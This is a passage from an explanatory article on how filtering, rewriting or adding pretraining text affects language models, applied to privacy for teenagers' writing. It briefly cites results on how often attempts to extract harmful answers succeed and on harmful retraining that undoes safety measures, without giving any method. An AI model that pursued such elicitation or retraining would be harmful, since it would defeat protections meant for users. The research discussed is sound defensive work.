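More encouragingly, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. When trained to decline medical questions, a filtered model did so twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training. But the filtered models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another.

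The researchers think the models had learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. That ability would help much less with estimating a writer's age. Teenagers' posts would look fairly familiar to a model trained on adults' posts, and even if they didn't, the model might be unable to tell a 12-year-old from a 17-year-old. A company could train a separate age classifier on data from people who had consented, and keep minors' writing out of the main model's training data.

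### Rewriting and adding text

Developers can rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it or keeping it as it is. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered training data, rewrote harmful web text as educational material, labelled unsafe passages and added examples of refusing harmful requests. Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss of performance on standard tests. That result does not show how much the filtering contributed. O'Brien and colleagues later tested versions of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

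A developer could in principle rewrite a teenager's post to keep the subject but remove the names, places and personal style. This might preserve some ordinary accounts of teenage life without making the writer easy to identify. No experiment has measured how well this approach would protect minors, and an unusual event could still identify someone after careful rewriting.

Adding text may change a model's portrayals more reliably than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how descriptions of AI in the training data affect a model's behaviour. Models trained on examples of AI systems making good decisions in serious situations behaved better than models trained without them. The study suggests combining added examples with selective filtering of especially harmful text.

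The same approach might improve portrayals of teenagers, although the study covered only descriptions of AI. The teenagers who worked with Wolfe and colleagues were optimistic that AI could correct media stereotypes if it learned from teenagers themselves. A developer that excludes minors' writing for privacy reasons could still train on accounts that teenagers write for that purpose, with permission from them and their parents. There would be far fewer of these accounts than posts in a web crawl, but unlike with crawled posts, the developer would know the writers' ages and have consent.
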